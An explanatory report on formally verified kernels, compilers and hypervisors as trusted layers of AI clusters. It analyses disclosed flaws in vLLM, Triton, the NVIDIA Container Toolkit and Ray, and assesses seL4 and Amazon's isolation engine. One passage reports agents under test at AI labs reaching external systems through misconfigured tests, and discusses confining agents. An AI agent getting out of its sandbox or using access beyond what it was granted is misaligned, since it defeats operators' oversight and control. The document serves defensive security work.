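# Verified kernels, compilers and runtimes as trusted components of AI infrastructure

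## Verified software and the layers of an AI cluster

Formal verification means proving that software meets its specification, a precise statement in logic of what the software must do, for every input the specification covers. A machine checks each step of the proof. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) traces the idea to papers by Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969; industry made little use of it before the end of the 1980s. Since 2005, formal verification has been applied to software that many people run, including a C compiler, an operating-system kernel (the most privileged part of an operating system), cryptographic code in the Firefox browser and, most recently, the component that isolates customers' virtual machines from one another in part of Amazon's cloud.

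AI developers train and serve their models on clusters, large groups of machines fitted with accelerators such as GPUs. The models depend on a great deal of ordinary software, almost none of which has been formally verified. Anyone who builds or buys a cluster can ask which parts of this software could be replaced with verified ones, and what that would gain. Some researchers want proofs about how general AI systems behave, but the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even a model of a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Proofs about the underlying software are a fallback. They concern ordinary programs of limited size, and they may remain useful if proofs about general AI behaviour never scale.

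### A contract for copying bytes

Consider a function that copies n bytes from a source into a buffer that holds m bytes.

```
copy(dst, src, n):
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        dst[i] = src[i]
        i = i + 1
```

Its specification is a contract. The precondition, which must hold before the call, is n ≤ m. (A full contract would also require the source to hold at least n bytes and the two regions not to overlap; we assume both here.) The postcondition, which must hold on return, is that dst[k] equals src[k] for every k from 0 to n − 1 and that no other byte of the program's data has changed.

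The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that holds each time execution reaches the top of the loop. Here, the invariant is that i ≤ n, the first i bytes have arrived, and nothing else has changed. It holds trivially at the start, when i is 0. The body of the loop runs only when i < n, and n ≤ m, so i < m and the write stays inside the buffer. After the write, the invariant holds for i + 1. When the loop ends, i = n, and the invariant implies the postcondition. The loop always ends because n − i decreases by one on each pass. The proof covers every buffer size, length and possible content.

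The contract rules out writes past the end of the buffer, partial copies, damage to neighbouring data and endless loops. Writing past the end of the buffer violates memory safety, which requires that a program only read and write memory it may use at that moment. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* uses the term "total correctness" for contracts that also require the program to terminate, and notes that these contracts imply memory safety and freedom from runtime errors.

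The proof doesn't cover calls with n > m, so the caller has to show that n ≤ m at the point of the call. Attempts to prove this tend to uncover real mistakes. The Internet Worm of 1988 spread partly through fingerd, a small network service that read input of unlimited length into a fixed-size buffer. The National Academies note that in normal use the flaw rarely caused anything worse than a mysterious crash. A programmer who tried to verify fingerd against a contract like the one above would have been unable to prove n ≤ m at the call, because nothing in the program limits n.

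### Functional correctness and refinement

Code is functionally correct if it does what its specification requires in every case the specification covers. For the copy function, the specification is the contract. An operating-system kernel has many operations that act on shared state, and its specification is usually an abstract machine much simpler than the code. The proof then has to relate the behavior of the code to that of the abstract machine.

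The relation is called refinement. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, define it for the operating-system kernel of that name. Write execution(A, s, e) for the set of observable states that machine A can reach from the starting state s through a sequence of events e. The code C refines the specification A when, for every s and every e,

execution(C, s, e) ⊆ execution(A, s, e).

This means the code can do nothing that the specification rules out. The verifier usually proves this by relating states of the code to states of the specification, showing that each step of the code matches a step the specification allows, and extending the result to sequences of any length by induction. The specification may leave choices open. For example, if a memory allocator's specification allows it to return any free block, code that always returns the lowest free block refines that specification.

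Refinement saves labour because, once the code refines the specification, a verifier can prove many further properties on the simple abstract machine and transfer them to the code. Murray and colleagues estimate that this cut the effort of their security proof by about an order of magnitude.

Verification does not help if the specification is wrong. The National Academies give the example of a service specified to parse and execute a line of input. A proof could show that the service executes arbitrary input, as specified, but not whether it should. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* makes the general point that proofs can show that an implementation matches its specification, but not that the specification fits the world. A proof also depends on assumptions. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists the correctness of the Rust compiler and of the hardware among the assumptions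 for Amazon's isolation component. These parts belong to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose failure can break the security property in question.

### Noninterference

A correct program can still leak secrets. Noninterference is the property that one party's secrets cannot change what another party observes. Amazon Science explains it with two machines, A and B, each with a public register that an observer can read and a private register that the observer cannot. Suppose both public registers hold 0 and the private registers differ, so the machines look the same to the observer. Both then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds 1. If only A's private register holds 1, A's public register changes to 1 while B's stays at 0, and the observer can tell the machines apart.

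| | Public register | Private register |
|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0 | 0 |
| B, before | 0 | 1 |
| A, after | 0 | 0 |
| B, after | 1 | 1 |

The observer can now tell A from B and so knows the private value. This violates noninterference, which requires two states that look the same to an observer before a step to look the same after it. A program that sets the public register to 1 in every case would meet this requirement.

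The definition compares two runs. No single run of the leaking program looks wrong, so a test that inspects one output at a time can miss the leak. The leaking program is also memory-safe, and it is functionally correct if its specification requires that branch, so secrecy has to be proved separately.

Refinement does not automatically guarantee secrecy either. The specification of the allocator described earlier permits it to return any free block. Code that picks the block according to another customer's secret therefore still refines the specification, but the address it returns reveals the secret. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by using a formulation of noninterference that refinement preserves, so a proof about the abstract machine also holds for the C code.

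Real systems need exceptions, because a virtual machine that sends a network packet deliberately reveals information. According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the theorem for Amazon's component allows permitted flows of this kind. Information can also leak through timing, power or shared hardware state, and these leaks are called side channels. If the program in the table wrote the same public value in both cases but took longer when the private register held 1, an observer who timed it would learn the secret. The proof by Murray and colleagues does not model the hardware's fine-grained timing.

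### What tests, model checkers and provers cover

Testing checks only the runs that someone performs. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, put the number of possible inputs to a program that reads one megabyte at around 10^1,000,000, compared with 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Good test suites are designed to run every line or branch at least once, but the National Academies cite empirical studies in which deployed software failed in code that the tests had executed without exposing the fault. Property-based testing tools improve the odds of finding a fault by generating many inputs and checking the postcondition on each.

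A model checker explores all the states a system can reach, provided there are few enough of them. For ordinary code, engineers often use bounded model checking, which covers every run up to a limit. With a limit of 16 bytes, it would check the copy function on every input of up to 16 bytes, but not on longer ones. Bounded checking suits locks and protocols, where a few threads are usually enough to expose a bad interleaving.

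Verifiers based on SMT solvers have no such limit. An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides many logical formulas about numbers and memory. In Verus, Dafny and SPARK, the programmer writes the contract and the loop invariant beside the code, and the tool turns them into formulas for the solver to check, such as "if i < n and n ≤ m, then i < m". The solver must also be trusted, and the automation can be brittle. Renaming a variable or reordering some definitions can make a proof that worked the day before fail or time out, which the National Academies call proof instability.

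A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq or Lean, checks each step of a proof that people or machines write. Only a small core of the program can create theorems, as the article *Isabelle/HOL* explains, so a bug elsewhere cannot cause a false statement to be accepted as proved. The logic can express whole-system properties such as noninterference. Proof assistants require much more human work than SMT-based tools, though this may be changing. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out that a proof written by an AI system also gives real assurance, because the checking core is small and contains no AI.

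In practice, teams combine these methods. Mulligan reports that the Amazon team used Isabelle/HOL for the main theorems, the Verus and Iris proof frameworks for the locks and barriers, the bounded model checker Kani, and property-based testing. Even the seL4 project runs hundreds of tests for every change to its code. Some check assumptions about the hardware, and others check whether the specification describes what the developers meant, which no proof against that specification could do.

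### From firmware to orchestration

The lowest software layer in an AI cluster is the accelerator's firmware, which consists of small programs that run on processors inside the GPU and start and manage the chip. NVIDIA already writes some of its GPU firmware in SPARK. The next layer up is the driver, which runs on the host machine, sends work to the GPU and sets up the memory the two share. NVIDIA ships its Linux driver as several modules that load into the operating-system kernel, so a fault in any of them occurs at the highest privilege level. A hardware unit called an IOMMU limits which memory a device can reach, but this protection depends on software configuring it correctly.

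A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Many clusters use one, particularly when their operators rent machines to outsiders. The host operating system, nearly always Linux, manages processes, files and devices. A container runtime on top of it starts programs in containers, each with its own view of files and processes. Containers on the same machine share one operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can undo the separation between all of them.

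Compilers are harder to assign to one layer because they produce the code for all the others. Besides compilers for C, C++ and Rust, an AI cluster needs compilers for GPU programs, the functions that run on an accelerator (also called GPU kernels). A communication library moves data between accelerators, for example to add up the results of a training step computed on thousands of chips. The framework, usually PyTorch, provides the operations researchers use to build a model. A serving engine loads the trained model, groups incoming requests and returns answers. The engine and the software it depends on form the serving stack. Orchestration software, such as Kubernetes, decides which machine runs which job.

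The testbed in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) is an example of a real serving stack. It consists of the serving engine vLLM on PyTorch, with the FlashAttention-3 library, GPU programs written in the Triton language and, on NVIDIA hardware, the CUDA toolkit. Most of this is open source, but the CUDA toolkit is proprietary, so outsiders can prove little about its source code because only the vendor can read it.

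Attestation, a statement signed by hardware that identifies the software it is running, applies across the layers. Without it or something similar, a remote user cannot know whether the verified component is the one actually running.

The software in these layers is dauntingly large. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) measures a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that spans nearly all the layers by function. Each project was chosen because a primary source documents its use in production. For Linux, the blogger sk ran four counting tools on the first release candidate of version 7.2 in June 2026 and reported the results in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. The 43 million includes comments, blank lines and documentation; the code alone is between 30.5 and 32.5 million lines, depending on the tool. In *Lines by C vs Rust* (2026), daroc, an editor at the Linux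 news site LWN, independently counted 19.2 million lines of C in version 6.19, close to sk's 19.6 million for version 7.2.

| Software | Lines | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, as in Murray and colleagues | 8,830 | Functional correctness and noninterference |
| iFACTS, British air traffic control | 250,000 | Functional correctness, no runtime exceptions |
| AMD's GPU driver in Linux 7.2-rc1 | about 6.35 million | None |
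| Linux 7.2-rc1, code only | 30.5 to 32.5 million | None for the whole |
| Reference AI stack, 48 projects | 82.6 million | None for the whole |
| Further packages that the stack pulls in | 309 million | None for the whole |

Linux is thus more than 3,000 times the size of the code in that seL4 proof. The iFACTS system, which the National Academies think may be the largest formally proven system, shows that proofs can cover well over ten thousand lines of code. But iFACTS is written in a restricted language without true pointers, and one GPU driver is about 25 times larger than iFACTS.

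These ratios overstate the problem somewhat. Much of Linux consists of drivers that load only when the matching hardware is present, and part of AMD's driver is generated tables of register definitions. More importantly, a small component can matter far more than its line count suggests. In 1981 John Rushby coined the term "separation kernel" for a minimal component that only enforces isolation and leaves scheduling and allocation policy to other software. If every access to a customer's memory has to pass through such a component, bugs in the large hypervisor around it don't allow the hypervisor to read that memory. Amazon designed its isolation component this way. The approach works for isolation because the rule to enforce is short, but nobody has found an equally short rule that would make a whole serving engine safe.

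### What there is to protect

Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are the most obvious asset to protect, since whoever copies them has the model. Nearly every layer handles them as they pass through storage, host memory and accelerator memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a lightweight hypervisor and operating system for AI workloads might be verifiable and would help to protect weights, though it expects difficult trade-offs with performance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes verifying a narrower property, that network infrastructure prevents a machine or an AI agent from uploading more than a set amount of data. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to upload them, whichever program on the machine the thief controlled. This assumes that the data has no other way out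 and that the weights can't be compressed much.

A serving engine often processes requests from many users in one batch on the same accelerator. One user's prompt should not affect what another user sees, a property called noninterference. Strict noninterference is probably unachievable there, because the size of a batch can change response times and even the rounding of the arithmetic. A realistic specification would have to define how much of this influence is acceptable.

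Training integrity means that a training run produces the model it should, given the chosen data and code. An attacker may tamper with a run, but a miscompiled GPU program or a faulty sum in the communication library can also corrupt the weights without causing a crash. The relevant property is functional correctness, which matters here far more for compilers and numerical code than for hypervisors.

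Confining agents is the newest of these concerns. An agent is an AI system that runs commands and writes code on its own, and its operator wants to confine it to the files, machines and network connections it was given. Ordinary sandboxes were designed to guard against human attackers and other people's buggy programs. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod warn that developers now use the same flawed mechanisms to contain AI trained to find security vulnerabilities. For agents on shared infrastructure, *AI Security Priorities* calls for verified boundaries between them, limits on how fast information can pass from one to another, and audit logs with proof that they are complete and unaltered.

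Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod's example of a goal is a proof, down to the binary code, that a hypervisor securely encloses untrusted AI components. If the hypervisor were written in Rust, the proof would require well-validated mathematical definitions of the processor architecture, Rust, the Rust compiler's intermediate language, and linking and loading. Researchers have built several of these definitions separately, but how to reason about them in combination is still an open problem.

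## Finding which attacks a verified layer could stop

Before choosing a verified component, an operator of AI systems can review how attackers have broken into such systems. For each case, the operator can ask which layer failed, which property the attack violated, and whether a proof of that property would have prevented the attack.

Once a flaw is public, anyone can write a specification that excludes it, so in hindsight nearly every flaw looks preventable by proof. A fairer test is whether the developers would have specified the property it violated before they knew of the attack. Memory safety passes this test because it applies to every program. A rule about who may submit jobs passes only if the developers had already decided to have such a rule. If a cheaper remedy, such as a memory-safe language, a different design or a correct setting, would have stopped the same attack, a proof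 may be a poor use of money.

### Twelve disclosed flaws

The table below applies these questions to twelve flaws in four products. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs. Triton Inference Server is NVIDIA's serving engine and is unrelated to the Triton language for GPU programs. vLLM is an open-source serving engine. Ray, which Anyscale maintains, is a framework for running Python programs across many machines.

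A flaw qualified if it affected one of these products, was published or exploited in 2024 or later, and had its cause described in a vendor's bulletin, a project's advisory or a public database. Ray's flaw has been public since November 2023 but qualifies because attackers used it afterwards. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025082211* (2025) covers nine Triton flaws, and the firm published six more that day. These are too many to list, so the table keeps four that differ in cause or effect.

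This list is not a random sample, so its proportions don't show how often each kind of fault occurs. It leaves out attacks on GPUs and their drivers, such as GPUBreach, and flaws in the programs that read model files. AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws, as the American research organisation RAND warns in *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), so the entries will age quickly, though the kinds of fault should last longer.

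| Flaw | Published | Layer | Kind of fault | Remedy that would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, CVE-2025-23319 | August 2025 | Serving engine | Memory error | Memory-safe language or proof |
| Triton, out-of-bounds read | August 2025 | Serving engine | Memory error | Memory-safe language or proof |
| Triton, CVE-2025-23328 | September 2025 | Serving engine | Memory error | Proof; memory-safe language in part |
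| Triton, CVE-2025-23323 | August 2025 | Serving engine | Logic error (integer overflow) | Proof |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Container runtime | Logic error (late change after a check) | Different design, or a proof that models interference |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Container runtime | Logic error (untrusted search path) | Different design; proof only with a broad specification |
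| vLLM, CVE-2024-9053 | March 2025 | Serving engine | Unsafe design | Different design |
| vLLM, CVE-2024-11041 | March 2025 | Serving engine | Unsafe design | Different design |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-29783 | March 2025 | Serving engine | Unsafe design | Different design |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-32444 | April 2025 | Serving engine | Unsafe design and unsafe default | Different design |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Serving engine | Unsafe design | Different design, or a closed network |
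| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | November 2023 | Orchestration | Unsafe design or misconfiguration (disputed) | Different design or correct configuration |

### Memory errors in Triton

The first two Triton flaws resemble the copy function without its precondition. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) records an out-of-bounds write in the Python backend of all server versions before 25.07. An attacker could trigger it with a request, and NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for Triton lists remote code execution among the possible results. The second flaw is in a function that loads data from shared memory. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), the function did not properly check user-supplied data, so an attacker could read past the end of a data structure without logging in.

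Trying to prove the code correct would have exposed both mistakes, as it would have with fingerd. But a memory-safe language would probably have been the better choice for these two flaws. It checks that each memory access stays within bounds, usually while the program runs, and rewriting a function in such a language normally takes much less work than proving it correct.

The case for a proof is stronger when the damage is an outage. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23328* describes another out-of-bounds write, rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, that stops the server from working but doesn't affect confidentiality or integrity. A memory-safe language would catch the bad write, but programs often stop when they hit such an error, so the attacker might still cause the outage. A proof that no request can cause a runtime error would rule out both the write and the stop.

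The same applies to the integer overflow in Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025082221* (2025), which also leads to denial of service. An integer overflow happens when a result is too large for the variable that stores it. In many languages, the value wraps round to a small or negative number, and a length check that relies on it can pass when it should fail. Some memory-safe languages stop the program instead. A verifier that checks for runtime errors requires the programmer to prove that the result always fits. Restarting the server automatically takes less work than verification and shortens outages, but the attacker can send the same request again.

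### Logic errors in the Container Toolkit

Giving a container GPU access requires elevated permissions on the host. The Container Toolkit does part of this setup in hooks, small programs that run while the container starts. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in some of these hooks that lets an attacker run code with elevated permissions. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0, and the institute classes it as an untrusted search path, meaning a program looks for something it needs in a place an attacker can influence.

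Shared clouds are especially exposed, because a container may be all that separates one customer's workload from another's. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that the flaw threatens managed AI services. Wiz, the cloud security company that discovered it, says its researchers had earlier used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

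A memory-safe language wouldn't have prevented this flaw, since the hook can load the wrong code without any bad memory access. A proof of the hook's functional correctness could easily have missed it too, because such a proof starts from the hook's own code and may take as given everything the operating system loads alongside it. To catch the flaw, the specification would have to cover where the loaded code comes from and who can influence that. A developer who thought of this could design the hook to take nothing from the container, which is much less work than writing that specification and proving the hook meets it.

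NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for the Container Toolkit describes a different fault, CVE-2025-23359, which affects the default configuration. An attacker can change something after the program checks it but before the program uses it. The copy function shows why proofs can miss this. Suppose the length n is stored in memory that another program can write. The caller checks that n ≤ m, the other program then increases n, and the copy runs past the end of the buffer. The earlier proof assumed that n stayed the same. A proof about concurrent programs would have exposed the mistake, because it requires the code to be correct whatever the other program does. Copying n to private memory before checking it fixes the problem.

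### Unsafe messages in vLLM

The five vLLM flaws all come from the decision to have parts of the engine exchange messages in pickle, Python's format for turning objects into bytes and back. A pickle can contain instructions that run when a program loads it, so anyone who can supply the bytes can run code on the receiving machine.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-9053* (2025) describes this fault in a server that handles remote calls to the engine, and OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025) describes it in a message queue. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) records it again in vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a system that moves cached data between serving machines. A second Mooncake flaw followed about six weeks later. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025) reports that the unprotected connections also listened on every network interface, which made it more likely that an attacker could reach them. OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5*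 (2025) gives this second flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 but notes that deployments without Mooncake are safe.

A proof would not have prevented any of these, because a verified implementation of pickle would still run the attacker's code, as the format prescribes. A memory-safe language would not have helped either, because Python already is one. The remedy is to use a format that carries only data and to authenticate the sender. After that change, verifying the code that reads the new format becomes useful.

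Replacing a design late can be difficult. The fifth flaw affects clusters in which several machines run vLLM together. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) explains that secondary machines load pickled data from the primary one, so an attacker who controls the primary machine can then compromise the others. The maintainers decided not to fix the flaw because, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, the fix would have been invasive and the old engine that contained the flaw was already off by default. The newer engine is unaffected, and the maintainers advised anyone still using the old one to keep it on a secure network.

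### Ray and the missing login

Ray lets people submit jobs to a cluster, and for years it had no built-in way to check who they were. Anyone who could reach a cluster could therefore run programs on it. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* describes a campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 against organisations in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other sectors.

Anyscale denies that this is a vulnerability. Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024) quotes the company as saying that "Ray's security boundary is outside of the Ray cluster", so users must keep untrusted machines away from it. On this view, the victims misconfigured their networks. The alternative view is that a system that runs any program it receives should require a login by default. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) marks the flaw as disputed and notes that users can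 turn on token authentication in version 2.52.0 or later.

Events have supported the second view. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* reports that the firm first saw thousands of exposed Ray servers and found more than 200,000 in scans in late 2025. Oligo confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Even so, many operators evidently did not follow the advice. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* reports that attackers ran cryptocurrency miners on the clusters they took over.

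A proof that Ray matched Anyscale's specification would have changed nothing, because that specification lets anyone on the network submit a job. Adding a rule about who may submit jobs would provide most of the benefit, even without a proof that Ray enforces it.

### What a proved isolation layer would contain

A verified layer can also limit the damage when a component above it fails, whatever the fault. If a cloud provider gives each customer a separate virtual machine and a verified hypervisor keeps the machines apart, an attacker who uses the Container Toolkit flaw to escape from a container still can't leave the virtual machine or reach other customers' data. This is probably the strongest reason to verify an isolation layer, because the protection doesn't depend on predicting the next flaw.

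The hypervisor cannot protect data that the compromised component needs for its work. A serving engine needs the weights and the users' prompts in its memory, so an attacker who takes over vLLM inside a perfectly isolated virtual machine can read both. The hypervisor also can't detect malicious content in the messages it permits. Machines that serve one model together have to communicate, and a verified hypervisor would deliver a malicious pickle sent from one to another.

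In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached external computer systems, in some cases through misconfigured tests (Ondrejka, 2026, *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*). A proved isolation layer would prevent an agent from exceeding the access its configuration grants. But if the configuration mistakenly includes a route to the internet, the agent can use it without violating the proved property. Operators therefore need to check the configuration separately, for instance by confirming before each test that no chain of permitted connections leads from the agent's machine to the internet. The proof is still valuable because without it an agent might find a way around a correct configuration.

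### RAND's five security levels

The value of a verified layer also depends on the attacker. RAND (2024) defines five security levels for model weights, each assuming a more capable attacker than the last. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions, which set rough limits on the people, time and money behind one operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget |
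|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
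| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far fewer resources than the other attackers at Level 3, but they already have access to sensitive systems.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights. Software proofs directly address perhaps eight of them: four ways of exploiting ordinary software flaws, two weaknesses in the access control system, flaws in machine-learning software, and prompts that cause a system to run code. Proofs do nothing to prevent bribery or a break-in at the data centre. RAND stresses that spending more on defending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in the defences against another.

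None of the twelve flaws involves a stolen credential, because vulnerability databases record faults in products, not leaked passwords. This omission is serious because a verified hypervisor cannot distinguish an engineer from a thief who has the engineer's password. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigurations, though they were rating how feasible it is to steal research techniques, not counting incidents.

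At Levels 1 and 2, then, operators should usually spend their money on updates, logins and correct settings before proofs. Verification begins to look attractive at Level 3, where RAND advises defenders to assume that attackers may know of unreported flaws, which no update fixes. RAND also asks that any code with access to the weights offer only simple operations and use as little outside code as possible. Such code is small enough that a proof might be affordable.

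RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, lists 262 controls for reaching that level. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the US standards institute NIST, to address 31 highly feasible kinds of attack by organised criminals and insiders. It expects that an organisation can implement the controls in stages within six to 12 months. An operator on that schedule would do better to adopt components that already have proofs than to start new proofs.

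At Level 4, the 2024 benchmark stops relying on software assurances at the most critical points and calls for hardware to enforce the rules there. Its summary of measures lists formal verification only at Level 5, for key hardware components. Unknown flaws are always possible in ordinary software, so this caution makes sense. The argument is less persuasive for a small verified component, although its proof still assumes that the processor works correctly.

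The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these upper levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND said in 2024 that Level 5 was not yet achievable, though its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* now proposes a restricted design that operators could build with existing technology. The benchmark requires two independent security layers at Level 3, four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5. A verified hypervisor could be one of these layers, but two layers that depend on the same processor can fail together.

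## Isolating workloads with verified hypervisors and kernels

On a machine that several customers share, one component controls which memory each customer's programs can reach. Usually this is Linux with its built-in hypervisor, KVM, or a cloud provider's own hypervisor, and very few of these have been proved correct. Engineers have either written a small operating-system kernel from scratch and proved it correct, as the seL4 team did, or separated the isolation code from a large hypervisor and proved only that part correct, as Amazon did.

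### The proof of seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that provides little more than memory management, threads, message passing and access control. Drivers, file systems and networking run on top of it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and the operations the holder may perform on it.

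In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues describe the kernel at several levels of detail in Isabelle/HOL. The abstract specification defines what each system call does but leaves some choices open, for example by letting the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run. The next level is an executable model, which the team wrote in Haskell and translated into Isabelle/HOL. It fixes the data structures and algorithms, including how the scheduler picks a thread. The level below that is the C code. The team avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, such as goto statements and function pointers, and gave the remaining subset a precise meaning in logic.

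A refinement proof connects each level to the one above. With A for the abstract specification, E for the executable model and C for the code, the result is

execution(C, s, e) ⊆ execution(E, s, e) ⊆ execution(A, s, e).

Much of the work went into proving invariants, such as that kernel objects never overlap and that every reference points to an object of the right type. Each system call must preserve every invariant, so a small new feature can force changes throughout the proof.

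The 2009 version of seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Running and testing it had exposed 16 defects, and the proof of the C code exposed another 144. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, the proof was about a quarter of a million lines long when the team first announced it, nearly 30 lines for each line of C, and has since grown much longer. The same article reports that the developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts since. That is a strong record, although far fewer attackers have studied seL4 than Linux.

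A proof about C code covers the compiled binary only if the compiler translated the code correctly. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) removes that assumption for one processor family. Its tool takes a binary from an ordinary compiler, derives the binary's behavior from a formal model of the processor, and uses SMT solvers to show, function by function, that it matches the behavior of the C code. The result applies only to that binary, so developers have to repeat the check after each build. Checking a binary takes much less work than proving a compiler correct, and developers can keep using GCC.

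How much has been proved depends on the processor. The proofs are most complete for 32-bit Arm, where they cover functional correctness, the compiled binary, integrity (a program can change only what its capabilities permit) and noninterference. 64-bit RISC-V comes close. For 64-bit Arm, the proof of the C code came later, and the security proofs have lagged behind it. On x86-64, the architecture of most GPU servers, the proof shows that the C code matches the specification but doesn't cover the binary or the security properties. The project publishes a list of verified configurations, and a kernel built with any other settings is unverified, even if its code is similar.

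The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as its manual describes and that the start-up code, assembly routines and handling of processor caches are correct. Many devices use direct memory access, reading and writing memory without going through the processor, and a device that can reach the kernel's own memory can undo everything the proofs established. The proofs therefore assume that direct memory access is off or that trusted software confines it. GPUs rely on it constantly, so turning it off is not an option for them.

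### What an AI host on seL4 would need

seL4's best-known deployment is a helicopter. In a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, Boeing moved the mission computer of its unmanned Little Bird to seL4 and ran Linux in a virtual machine on top. Professional attackers who had full control of that virtual machine failed to reach the rest of the system. Other users include makers of defence communication equipment and the carmaker NIO, which built an in-car operating system on seL4. All of these are embedded systems with a fixed set of programs and devices, unlike a server that accepts new jobs every minute.

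The most obvious obstacle to running AI jobs on seL4 is the lack of drivers. No GPU maker supports seL4, and nobody is likely to rewrite a driver with millions of lines. The practical solution, which Boeing used, is to run Linux as a guest in a virtual machine on top of seL4. The guest controls the GPU directly and runs the vendor's driver and the whole serving stack. seL4 separates this guest from others on the machine, but the software inside the guest is as exposed as before.

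This arrangement depends on seL4's support for guests, which the proofs cover unevenly. The Arm proofs include a configuration that uses the processor's virtualization features, but the x86-64 proof does not. Each guest also needs a monitor, a program that emulates the hardware the guest needs. The monitor has no proof, but it runs as an ordinary program with capabilities for its own guest only, so a fault in it should not harm other guests. The IOMMU matters more, since it alone prevents a guest from using its GPU to read another guest's memory. The x86-64 proof does not cover the code that configures the IOMMU.

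The third obstacle is the number of cores. The seL4 proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single core, while GPU servers often have a hundred or more. seL4 has a multicore version that uses a lock to let one core into the kernel at a time, but the proofs don't apply to it. An operator could satisfy the assumption by running a separate copy of the kernel on each core, with its own memory. A Linux guest that needs 32 cores would then depend on 32 kernels and on new code to coordinate them.

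Speed is less of a concern, because Klein and colleagues measured message passing on an Arm processor at close to the speed of the fastest unverified kernels of the same family. But on an x86-64 GPU server with many cores, the isolation would depend almost entirely on code that the proofs don't cover. seL4 is a better fit for small machines with one job. The gateway that limits how much data can leave a cluster is a good candidate, because it needs a network driver and a short program but no GPU.

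### How Amazon split its hypervisor

Since 2017, the Nitro Hypervisor had enforced isolation between customers of EC2, Amazon's service for renting machines, but it also contained device drivers and business logic and was not designed for verification. Amazon's engineers moved the isolation code into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and took away the hypervisor's privileges. According to Amazon Science, the hypervisor still determines when to create, schedule and migrate virtual machines, but it must call the engine to carry out any operation that touches a customer's state.

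The engine controls the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. Mulligan calls this the engine's main task. A guest's operating system translates the addresses its programs use into addresses it treats as physical. The processor then uses the engine's tables to translate these into real physical addresses.

After customer A's machine shuts down, the hypervisor can send the engine a request, known as a hypercall, to give one of the machine's memory pages to customer B. The engine checks that the page is free, erases A's data and enters the page in B's table. If an attacker has taken over the hypervisor and requests a page that A is still using, the engine rejects the request. The attacker may still be able to harm A by never scheduling its machine, because scheduling is policy and stays with the hypervisor. None of the properties that Amazon has proved guarantees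 that a customer's machine will run.

### From restricted Rust to noninterference

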